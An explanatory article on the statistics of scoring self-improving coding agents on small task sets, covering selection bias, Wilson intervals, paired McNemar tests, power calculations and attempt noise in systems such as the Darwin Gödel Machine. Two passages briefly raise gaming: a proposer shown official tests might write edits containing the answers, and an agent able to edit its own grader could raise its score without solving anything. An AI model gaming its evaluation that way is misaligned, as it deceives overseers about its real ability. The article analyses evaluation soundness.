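# Statistical evaluation of self-improving AI agents on small task sets

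## What is a self-improving agent, and how is its improvement scored?

A self-improving AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that changes parts of itself and keeps the changes for later tasks. The language model usually stays fixed. The agent changes the software around it, called the harness or scaffold, which includes the prompts, the tools the model can call, the information stored between tasks, and the control code that decides what happens next. Since 2025, several research groups have built such agents for programming work and reported large gains, including a rise from 17% to 53% of tasks solved and another from 20% to 50%. Each percentage comes from a count of solved tasks, often in a set of 50 to 200, and often the same tasks were used to decide which changes the agent kept. How much can be inferred about the agent from such a count depends on scoring details that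 the headline figures leave out.

The ambition to build self-improving machines is much older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it from I. J. Good's 1966 speculation that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" through EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. EURISKO's user had to read its output and discard unproductive rules. An automatic grader does that job for current agents, so their progress can be no more trustworthy than the grader's scores.

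### One round of the loop

For an agent that fixes bugs, we call the current version the incumbent. A round begins when a proposer, which may be the agent itself or a second language model, studies records of past attempts and writes a change to the harness. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such proposer. OpenAI's model o1 receives the agent's source code, the log of a task the agent failed, the agent's patch, and the official tests that the patch did not pass. It then describes one improvement in the style of a bug report, and the agent makes that change to its own code. Showing the official tests to the proposer could lead to edits that contain the answers, but Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

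The edited version of the agent is called the candidate. The system runs it on a set of tasks, and a grader scores each attempt, meaning one run of one version on one task. Most of the figures below come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks drawn from real GitHub issues. The agent reads the issue and edits the project's code, and the grader runs tests to check that the edit resolves the issue and breaks nothing that worked before. Each attempt passes or fails, and the version's score is the share of its attempts that pass. This score is a fair measure only if the tests are sound.

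An acceptance rule then determines whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. The simplest, the greedy rule, accepts any higher score. If the incumbent solves 30 of 60 tasks and the candidate solves 34, the candidate becomes the new incumbent and the next round starts from its code. A run is the complete sequence of rounds from the starting agent to the final version.

Published systems tend to soften the greedy rule. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, store every version and have the best one so far write the next change. The Darwin Gödel Machine admits to its archive any candidate that compiles and can still edit code, even one whose score has fallen, and about half of the candidates in its SWE-bench run (51.3%) cleared that bar. Scores enter when the system draws the next parent from the archive. A version with score $\alpha$ and $n$ working offspring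 receives the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

and the chance of selection is proportional to $w$. With no offspring yet, a version that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth has a weight of 0.047. Weak versions therefore stay in play but seldom get extended. Under either scheme, task scores steer the search and also pick out the version that the researchers report at the end.

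### What changes, and what stays fixed

Ren and colleagues define self-improvement as an update that the system itself obtains and commits, either to the model's weights or to the harness. Updating the weights requires further training and produces slower, more lasting change, while harness changes take effect faster and are easier to undo. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the weights to future work because of the compute it requires, and nearly all the evidence on small task sets concerns harness edits with a frozen model.

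The edits are often mundane. The first version of the Darwin Gödel Machine could only view or overwrite whole files. Later versions could view a range of lines and replace a single string. The agent of Robeyns and colleagues wrote itself a similar editing tool and, at its ninth iteration, a tool for finding where a Python program defines a given name. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) lets the agent revise more, including its prompts, tools, memory, the policy by which the model interacts with its environment, and even its strategy for making revisions. The agent cannot change the evaluation signals or the division of tasks into training and test sets. This restriction matters because an agent that could edit its own grader could raise its score without solving anything.

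Self-improvement requires a change that persists across tasks, so retrying a task does not count. An agent that makes ten attempts at one bug and submits the best patch has spent more effort on that bug, but it starts the next bug unchanged. The distinction blurs when the persistent change is itself a rule about retrying. For example, one of the edits behind the best SWE-bench agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the agent check whether its patch is empty or touches only test files and, if so, start over, up to three attempts in all.

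### From proofs to test scores

The strictest design for a self-improving program contains no test tasks at all. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite helps. Its initial code includes a searcher that works through pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof. The theorem it needs states that making this rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is, where utility is

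$$u(s,Env)=E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\,\middle|\,s,Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's state, $Env$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at step $\tau$, and $T$ the end of the machine's lifetime. The expectation $E_\mu$ averages over the environment's possible responses. "Leaving the code as it is" includes continuing the search and possibly finding something better, so a rewrite that passes has been proved better than waiting. For this reason Schmidhuber calls the accepted rewrite globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms, resources and initial proof searcher. The drawback is that the machine cannot adopt any improvement whose value it cannot prove.

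Requiring proof that a change helps would rule out almost every change to an agent built on a language model. Whether a new search tool helps depends on how the model's training inclines it to use the tool, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. No axioms capture this, so they drop the proof and accept measured performance on a benchmark instead.

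A valid proof stays valid however often it is checked, but a benchmark score can change between runs. A candidate that solves 34 of 60 tasks today may solve 31 of the same 60 tomorrow. When no good change is available, a Gödel machine finds no proof and leaves its code alone, while a greedy loop keeps generating candidates and eventually accepts one that scores higher by luck.

### The founding results

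Robeyns and colleagues ran their loop for 15 iterations, mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a cost of about $7,000. They scored each version on a fixed random set of 50 SWE-bench Verified questions, 50 LiveCodeBench programming problems, and two benchmarks of their own for file editing and code navigation. To pick the version that would write the next edit, they used a utility function that gave half its weight to accuracy and a quarter each to cost and speed. The well-known rise from 17% to 53% was measured on the 50 SWE-bench questions. The team reused these questions at every iteration, used the results to help choose the best agent, and had no held-out set.

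Accuracy rose and fell between those two numbers. It reached 47% at iteration 9, fell to 27% at iteration 13, jumped to 53% at iteration 14 and ended at 51%. The headline figure is therefore the highest in a series that moved by as much as 26 points from one version to the next. Robeyns and colleagues' description of the experiment does not give the number of attempts per question. One pass-or-fail attempt at each of 50 questions can produce only even percentages, so odd scores such as 17% and 53% must come from some other count. A five-minute limit per problem also made the starting score artificially low by cutting off slow attempts, and the team attributes much of the early gain to faster file editing and lower cost. When they ran the loop on mathematics and science questions instead, it produced little improvement.

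Zhang and colleagues scored their candidates in stages. They first tested every candidate on 10 SWE-bench tasks to check that it could still edit code. Those that passed were tested on 50 more. A candidate that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive was tested on another 140, for 200 in all. After 80 candidates, the best agent scored 50.0%, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. The final score includes the 60 tasks used to select the agent for the full test. The 200 tasks are also a narrow sample, because the published list draws on three Python projects and 153 of the tasks concern one of them, the web framework Django. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same generation of Claude.

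Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 smaller programming tasks in six languages, using 10 tasks at the first stage and 50 at the second. The score on the 50 tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. They also ran the starting agent and the best agent on the whole benchmark, which few others have done, and the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench result comes from one run. On Polyglot, three runs gave a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which is evidence that the method reliably produces high scores on those tasks, but not of how well the agents would do on other tasks.

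The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, changed how the search picks a parent by judging each version on its descendants' successes as well as its own. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, cite its result as 56.7% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, or 34 tasks. Each task counts for 1.7 percentage points. In summarizing the result, they do not state how many runs and attempts produced it or whether the same 60 tasks guided the search.

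*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) extends the staged design. Its agent versions evolve in pairs that share logs and edits. Candidates attempt 10 tasks, then 50, and the top two go on to all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The paper reports a score of 71.0%, against 56.7% for a rival system that the team modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine. However, 71.0% matches a whole number of tasks out of 500 (355) but not out of 60, while 56.7% matches a whole number out of 60 (34) but not out of 500. The comparison may therefore be between a score on the full benchmark and a score on only 60 tasks. A safer comparison uses the lower-ranked agents, whose scores all fit a set of 60. The new system's third-best agent scored 63.3%, or 38 tasks, which is four more than the rival's best.

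Some of the climb from 20.0% to 71.0% may be due to a stronger model, because Weng and colleagues switched the agent from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through the run. The rival method followed the same schedule, so the switch does not favour either method. The team also tested the starting and evolved harnesses with the same models, and the evolved one scored higher with each. The Polyglot experiment had a cleaner design, with 10 tasks for evolution and 50 unseen ones for testing. However, its headline score of 88.3% equals 53 out of 60 and matches no whole number out of 50, which suggests that the total includes the 10 evolution tasks.

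| System and benchmark | Tasks at each stage of the search | Tasks behind the headline | Attempts per task | Runs | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, SWE-bench Verified | 50 | the same 50 | no figure | 1 | 17% to 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | 10, 60, 200 | 200, including the 60 | no figure | 1 | 20.0% to 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 10, then 50 | the same 50 | 1 | 3 | 14.0% to 38.0% |
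| Huxley-Gödel Machine, as Darzi and colleagues cite it | – | 60 | – | – | 56.7% |
| Group-Evolving Agents, SWE-bench Verified | 10, 60, 500 | apparently all 500 | no figure | 1 | 20.0% to 71.0% |
| Group-Evolving Agents, Polyglot | 10 | 50 unseen, perhaps with the 10 | 1 | 1 | 38.2% to 88.3% |

Other systems from 2026 are tested at the same scale. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) uses 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 11 projects, together with the 50 second-stage tasks of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Darzi and colleagues report that *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), with a newer model, solves 47 of the tasks in the 60-task subset (78.3%). *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists SWE-bench Verified results in a single column but marks three of them, including those of the Self-Improving Coding Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine, as scores on a subset.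 Ranking systems by that column therefore compares scores on different sets of tasks.

Darzi and colleagues select agents on one set of tasks and test them on another. Their search uses 48 tasks from HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, or 64 from Polyglot. They report scores on another 100 or 145 tasks respectively, averaged over twelve runs for each setting. Across two models and both benchmarks, their method gains between 4 and 8 points over the starting agent on the test tasks. These gains are a fraction of those in the founding work, but the comparison is loose because the search takes only 24 steps and the starting agents already solve more than 80% of the HumanEval+ tasks.

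### Why the task sets are small

Candidates are scored on so few tasks mainly because of cost. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one evaluation on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350, or nearly $6 a task. At that rate, all 500 tasks would cost about $2,900 per candidate, and scoring 80 candidates in full would cost about $233,000. The actual run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, because the first stage eliminated broken candidates cheaply and only a few reached 200 tasks. Weng and colleagues report similar costs a model generation later, with 60 tasks costing $370 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $120 with Haiku, and a complete run costing about $13,000.

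The cost also discourages teams from repeating an experiment, since a second run doubles the cost and yields no new agent to announce. The low cost of Polyglot, where 60 tasks with o3-mini cost $5, probably helps explain why Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment there. Within a fixed budget, testing each candidate on more tasks also means testing fewer candidates, and a team that wants a high final score has good reason to spend on more candidates instead.

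### What the score is meant to measure

A coding agent is meant to perform well on the whole population of tasks its makers intend it for, and the 60 old GitHub issues are only a sample. The true gain of a change is the difference in expected score between the two versions over that population, where "expected" means the average over endlessly repeated attempts. The incumbent solved 30 of the 60 tasks and the candidate solved 34, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. The true gain might be 6.7 points, 15, zero, or negative. Language models produce different text from one attempt to the next, so the same version can solve 30 tasks today and 33 tomorrow. A different sample of 60 tasks might also have suited the incumbent better.

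The selection set consists of the tasks whose scores decide which changes are kept. A held-out set consists of tasks that played no part in proposing or selecting changes. If the candidate is the best of 80, it was chosen partly because it solved 34 tasks on the selection set, so solving the same number on a held-out set would be stronger evidence of improvement.

The Polyglot result of the Darwin Gödel Machine shows the difference. On the 50 selection tasks, the starting agent solved 7 and the best agent solved 19, a gain of 24 percentage points. On all 225 tasks, they solved 32 and 69. If the results on the 50 selection tasks were the same in the full evaluation, the starting agent solved 25 of the other 175 tasks (14.3%) and the best agent solved 50 (28.6%). By this estimate, the success rate doubled on tasks that had almost no influence on the agent's design, but the gain was about 14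 points, compared with 24 on the selection set.

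## How small a difference can a few dozen tasks detect?

Suppose the incumbent and the candidate are fixed in advance, each attempts the same 60 tasks once, and they solve 30 and 34 respectively. The candidate was not chosen for its score, so the comparison avoids the inflation that comes from keeping the best of several candidates. Its lead of 6.7 percentage points is still weak evidence of a true gain, because a comparison of this size can reliably detect only gains of about 16 points or more.

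### The error in a single pass rate

An agent that attempts a different random sample of tasks will get a different score. The standard deviation of the score across such samples is its standard error. For a score $\hat p$ on $n$ tasks with one attempt each, the usual estimate is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

which comes to 6.4 points for 34 of 60. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing this figure next to every score. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, here from 44.1% to 69.2%. The 95% describes the method: over many repeated samples, 95% of the intervals should contain the true pass rate.

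That promise depends on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal curve. With few tasks, the approximation can fail badly. Scores near 0% or 100% do not spread symmetrically, and the formula estimates the spread from the score itself, so a lucky score also produces a misleading error bar. For example, an agent with a true pass rate of 90% solves every task in a set of 10, the size of the first stage in the Darwin Gödel Machine, about 35% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true rate. Across all possible scores for this agent, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 65% of the time.

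Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often this happens across a range of conditions. They drew true pass rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 80,000 sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Normal intervals fell short even at 100 questions, where the 95% version covered the truth 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to estimate their spread, also did poorly with few questions. Two alternatives worked well: a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior, and the interval that Wilson published in 1927,

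$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

Wilson's method includes every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising, and it calculates the standard error from each possible true rate instead of from the score. For 10 of 10, it gives an interval of 72% to 100%. For 34 of 60, it gives 44.1% to 68.4%, almost the same as the normal interval. The choice of interval therefore matters a lot for a 10-task screening stage or an agent that solves nearly everything, but very little for a mid-range score on 60 tasks. Bowyer and colleagues advise using the better methods regardless, because they take no extra effort and nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough for the normal approximation to be accurate.

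### What pairing gains

Wilson's interval for the incumbent runs from 38% to 62%, which overlaps heavily with the candidate's. But overlapping intervals are a crude way to compare two versions. If only the two totals were available, the standard error of the difference would be

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}\approx 9.1\text{ points}$$

and the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −11 to +24 points.

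The two versions attempted the same tasks, but this calculation assumes they attempted different ones. In the running example, both versions solve 26 tasks and both fail 22. The candidate alone solves 8 and the incumbent alone solves 4. Only these last 12, called the discordant tasks, provide evidence about which version is better. If we score each task +1 for a candidate win, −1 for a loss and 0 for agreement, the average is the gain of 6.7 points. Its standard error is 5.7 points, which narrows the interval to about −5 to +18 points.

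Pairing has cut the variance by a factor of 2.5, which is what 150 tasks would have achieved without it. The benefit depends on how far the two versions find the same tasks easy or hard, because

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares the paired test with the unpaired formula in Miller's paper across 40 pairs of models and reports a median efficiency gain of 2.15. Two versions of one agent usually share a language model and most of their code, so they should agree at least as often as two separate models.

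McNemar's test turns the discordant tasks into a probability. If neither version were better, each discordant task would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance that the candidate wins at least 8 of 12 tosses is

$$p=\sum_{j=8}^{12}\binom{12}{j}\frac{1}{2^{12}}=\frac{794}{4096}\approx 0.19.$$

If two versions are equally good but their results differ on 12 tasks, the candidate would thus lead by four or more tasks about one time in five. This one-sided probability counts only results that favour the candidate. The two-sided probability, which also counts equally large leads for the incumbent, is 0.39.

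Since the test ignores tasks on which the versions agree, a smaller set can give stronger evidence. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an illustration with 20 tasks, in which a new method fixes 8 of the baseline's failures and breaks 1 of its successes, for a two-sided p-value of 0.039. The candidate in the running example also wins 8 tasks, but it loses 4, which makes the evidence much weaker. A one-sided p-value below 0.05 requires at least five discordant tasks, because the probability of winning four out of four by chance is 0.0625.

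The exact binomial calculation matters at this scale because the chi-square approximation to McNemar's test, which many statistics packages offer, can make the evidence look stronger than it is. For 8 wins and 4 losses, the approximation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.12 instead of 0.19. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the exact test because several of its comparisons have fewer than about 25 discordant tasks, the usual minimum for the approximation. The exact test makes the evidence look slightly weaker than it is. A common compromise is the mid-p value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.13 here.

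Readers need the two discordant counts to check the result, whichever version of the test a team uses. From two percentages alone, they can't tell whether the candidate won 4 tasks and lost none ($p=0.06$) or won 14 and lost 10 ($p=0.27$). *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design neutron instruments, reports both counts so that readers can see how few tasks a difference depends on.

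### How many tasks a given gain needs

A large $p$-value does not show that the candidate is no better. The test may simply have had little chance of finding a real improvement. Power is the probability that a test detects a true gain of a stated size, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% chance of declaring a difference in either direction when there is none. Under those two conditions the smallest gain that $n$ tasks can detect is about

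$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the win, loss or tie on a single task. When the gain is small, $V$ is close to the proportion of discordant tasks, so $V=0.20$ if the versions disagree on a fifth of tasks.

With 60 tasks, $\delta$ is 16 points. A gain of that size means the candidate wins about 11 discordant tasks and loses about 1, which is far more lopsided than 8 to 4. The exact McNemar test has about 78% power for this gain, so the approximation is close. If the candidate's true gain were 6.7 points, a test on 60 tasks would detect it at most one time in five, and reaching 80% power would require about 350 tasks. A true gain of 3.4 points, roughly two tasks in 60, would require about 1,360 tasks for the same power.

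SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, enough to detect a difference of 5.6 points with one attempt per task. Zhang and colleagues estimated a cost of nearly $6 a task, so running 1,360 tasks would cost almost $8,000 for each version. A self-improving agent that advances through many small edits therefore makes most of its decisions about gains too small for its task set to detect.

Ordinary sampling noise cannot explain the largest gains in the founding papers. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on 200 SWE-bench tasks is more than six unpaired standard errors, though selection may have inflated it, and its gain on the whole of Polyglot is more than four. The closer comparisons between systems are much less secure. The third-best of the Group-Evolving Agents beat the rival system's best agent by four tasks in 60, the same lead as in the running example.

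Miller gives a more general form of the sample-size calculation and uses it to suggest that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000 questions. The example behind this number, which compares two models whose scores each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, contains an arithmetic error. Without pairing, the variance of the difference is 1/6. Pairing subtracts 1/12, which leaves 1/12, but Miller reports 1/9. Pairing therefore halves the variance instead of cutting it by a third, and the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference falls from 969 to about 727.

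A more important limitation is that the example assumes no randomness in the models' answers. If each model instead makes one pass-or-fail attempt per question, with the attempt variance of 1/6 that Miller uses elsewhere in the paper, the same formula gives about 3,600 questions. Two versions of one agent should agree more often than the models in that example. If their results differ on 20% of tasks, detecting a 3-point gain takes about 1,740 tasks. A thousand questions, which is more than enough when scores have no noise, is therefore too few when an agent attempts each question only once.

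### More tasks or more attempts

On some of the 12 discordant tasks, the results may differ because of luck in the attempts rather than a difference between the versions. Repeating the attempts averages out this luck but doesn't reduce the variation from the choice of tasks, so the two sources of variation need separate terms.

For task $i$, let $a_i$ be the probability that the incumbent solves it in one attempt and $b_i$ the probability that the candidate does. The true difference on that task is $b_i-a_i$, and $w$ is the variance of this difference across the population of tasks. The attempt variance $s$ is the average of $a_i(1-a_i)+b_i(1-b_i)$, which is zero for tasks that both versions always solve or always fail, and highest for tasks they solve half the time. If each version makes $k$ attempts at each of $n$ tasks, the variance of the measured gain is

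$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{w+s/k}{n}.$$

More attempts shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. Suppose $w=0.02$ and $s=0.18$, so that the total for one attempt matches the 0.20 used above. The table shows the smallest gain, in percentage points, that a test would detect with 80% power.

| Attempts per task | 60 tasks | 200 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
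| 5 | 8.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| No limit | 5.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

With 60 tasks, attempting each task five times instead of once nearly halves the smallest gain a team can detect. Further attempts help much less, and no number of them lowers it below about 5 points. To detect a gain of 3.4 points, a team must find more tasks or attempt all 500 in SWE-bench Verified four times each.

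When a new task takes the same effort as a repeated attempt, adding the new task is always the better choice. With a budget of $B=nk$ attempts per version, the variance equals $(wk+s)/B$, which grows with $k$. One attempt at each of 300 tasks can detect a difference of 7.2 points, compared with 8.6 for five attempts at each of 60 tasks. Repeats make sense when no more tasks are available, or when building a sound grader for each new task takes a lot of work.

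The assumption that $s$ is much larger than $w$ is consistent with published measurements. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimated both terms from question-level results covering more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, the noise from the attempts (prediction noise) was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions (data noise). On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about a sixth for two models still in training that had started from the same checkpoint. The values in the running example imply a ratio of a third, which falls between these.

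That training experiment also shows what the two techniques achieve together. An unpaired analysis of the two models found no meaningful difference. Pairing raised the gap to 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each question's results over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. On HumanEval, with 164 questions, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging reduce the smallest significant difference between typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4. (These figures are thresholds for significance, which a true gain of the same size would reach only half the time, so they are lower than gains detectable with 80% power.)

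Harness edits could have a larger $w$ than training checkpoints, because a new tool may greatly change the results on a few tasks and not affect the rest. An edit that moves 5% of tasks from never solved to always solved gains 5 points and has a $w$ of almost 0.05. A sample of 60 tasks contains three such tasks on average and sometimes none, so the gain would not be reliably detectable even with unlimited attempts at each task.

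Treating repeated attempts at the same bug as independent draws from the population of bugs understates the standard error. Five attempts at each of 60 tasks produce 300 results. For a score of 56.7%, the standard error is about 5.4 points with the attempt variance assumed above, but putting $n=300$ into the formula gives 2.9. Miller warns against this pooling, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, includes clustered standard errors to correct for it. The simplest remedy is to average the attempts at each task and compute the standard error from the 60 averages.

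### How much the same agent varies

The most direct measurements of attempt noise for coding agents come from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). The study tested three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, each in two harnesses and at two sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's word choices are. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

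The agents did not change between passes, but the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation across passes, $\sigma$, measures evaluation noise. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Evaluation noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 4.3 points on 60, or two to three tasks. The noise in the difference between two versions' scores on 60 tasks is about 6 points, nearly as large as the candidate's lead in the running example. The observed range of $\sigma$ also implies an $s$ between 0.05 and 0.32, with a median of about 0.23, which supports the value chosen above.

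Small differences early in an attempt grow as the agent acts on them. In one Django task, two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). One attempt then searched a single file and eventually inserted its code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. Across five attempts per task, DeepSWE-preview in one harness solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it solved 37.4% of tasks in some attempts and failed them in others.

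Setting the temperature to 0 left $\sigma$ as high as at the normal setting, or higher, in all six combinations of model and harness. Numerical rounding and the batching of requests still introduce variation at temperature 0, which in theory makes a model deterministic. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview's score also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller had advised against lowering the temperature on theoretical grounds. Forcing a model to give its most likely answer turns a question it would get right 60% of the time into one it always gets right, and a 40% question into one it always gets wrong. Variation between attempts then becomes variation between questions, which averaging over attempts cannot remove. Wang saw this on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, where prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

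Bjarnason and colleagues then calculated how many passes each agent needs before a test can detect a given improvement, from

$$k\ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gain. The next three columns of the table give their results at 80% power and a 5% significance level. The last column applies the same formula to 60 tasks with the rescaled median noise.

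| True gain | 500 tasks, σ = 0.7 | 500 tasks, σ = 1.5 | 500 tasks, σ = 1.8 | 60 tasks, σ = 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 | 295 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 | 74 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Two passes over the full benchmark can detect a gain of 5 points, but with only 60 tasks, detecting even that gain takes 12 attempts at each task. The founding experiments that report the number of attempts per task used only one.

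These requirements are also minimums because they leave out variation from the choice of tasks. All ten passes used the same 500 tasks, so $\sigma$ doesn't include this variation, and the formula sets $w$ to zero. Nine passes are enough to detect a 2-point gain on those 500 tasks, but a gain across the wider population the tasks came from would have to be about 2.7 points to be detectable if $w=0.02$.

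The passes also come from fixed agents. Restarting the self-improvement process produces different final agents, and evaluating one of them repeatedly does not measure that variation between runs.

### When the choice of tasks can be ignored

Leaving $w$ out is correct when the claim concerns only the tasks in the set. If a company only wants an agent to fix 60 known bugs, there is no wider population to sample. The detectable gain becomes $2.8\sqrt{s/(nk)}$, which is 15 points for one attempt per task, 4.9 for ten, and 1.5 for a hundred. With enough attempts, any difference on those 60 tasks becomes detectable. Wang gives the examples of a driving test whose questions are all published and a list of important open problems worth solving for their own sake.

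Most benchmark claims are broader than this, so their error bars need to include $w$. Wang criticises the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, because they reflect only the noise from repeated attempts. More attempts can make such intervals extremely narrow even if the 60 or 100 tasks happen to be unrepresentative.

An intermediate claim is that the candidate would score higher on a full benchmark, such as the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the 60 tasks are a random sample of those 500, the finite-population correction multiplies $w$ by $1-60/500$, or 0.88. The floor for unlimited attempts falls from 5.1 points to 4.8, so the narrower claim makes the experiment only slightly easier.

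### Tasks that come from the same project

All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but coding benchmarks break this assumption because many tasks come from the same project. An agent that fixes one Django bug is more likely to fix the next. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation within each group of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this adjustment tripled the standard error.

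For SWE-bench Verified the effect is milder. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, took the published results of 129 systems and repeatedly drew samples of 40 tasks from them. With tasks drawn at random, a system's score had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. With 20 tasks from each of two projects, it rose to 9.0, which made the 40 tasks about as informative as 26 random ones. The standard approximation for this inflation is

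$$\frac{SD_{\text{grouped}}}{SD_{\text{random}}}\approx\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks per project and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same project, typically about 0.04 here. Even a small $\rho$ matters when $m$ is large, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's final evaluation, where most of the tasks came from Django. Qiu studied the scores of single systems, and pairing will cancel some of the shared difficulty. It will not cancel an edit that happens to suit Django, since this raises the candidate's results on all the Django tasks together.

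A team cannot correct for this afterwards using the same small sample. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole projects, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, because one project contains no information about how projects differ. Spreading the tasks across projects works better, and five tasks from each of eight projects gave a slightly smaller standard deviation than 40 random tasks. Results from earlier systems can also supply the missing estimate of $\rho$. In these data, three earlier systems predicted the inflation for a typical new system almost as well as ten did. A self-improving agent produces such results in every round, so after a few rounds its developers can estimate the precision of their task set without extra runs.

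When a language model does the grading, the choice of judge adds error that more tasks or more attempts will not average out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) breaks down the variance in scores for 141 safety questions graded by three model judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, their disagreements on particular questions for another 16.7%, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. If the same judge grades both versions of the agent, any general harshness cancels out in the comparison, but a preference for one version's style of answer does not.

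## Can noisy scores identify the better change and the better method?

Self-improvement loops use scores to decide whether a candidate replaces the incumbent, and researchers use the same scores after the runs to rank self-improvement methods. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested both uses in *The Resolution Hypothesis* and found that the usual evaluations are often too noisy for either. They propose that self-improvement stalls because loops cannot identify helpful changes, even though proposers do write them. They define "resolution" as the smallest true improvement that an evaluation can reliably distinguish from noise.

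### The experiment

The study covers seven methods, all with frozen model weights. Four change only text. GEPA rewrites a prompt, SkillOpt-Lite and Trace2Skill write a "skill" (a page of advice that the agent reads before a task), and ReasoningBank stores lessons from earlier tasks in a memory. The other three, HarnessLens, Meta-Harness and AHE, edit more of the harness, such as tool descriptions or control code. Each run uses the same model for every role, so no method benefits from having a stronger model propose changes.

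Zeng and colleagues used six models and four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household chores in a simulated home), SpreadsheetBench, OfficeQA (questions about U.S. Treasury bulletins) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). They ran each method from start to finish at least eight times for each combination of model and benchmark they tested it on, and evaluated every final version 8 or 16 times on held-out tasks. In total, they made 1,030 runs and over 2.1 million test attempts. To limit costs, they used only three models for Terminal-Bench and for the three harness methods.

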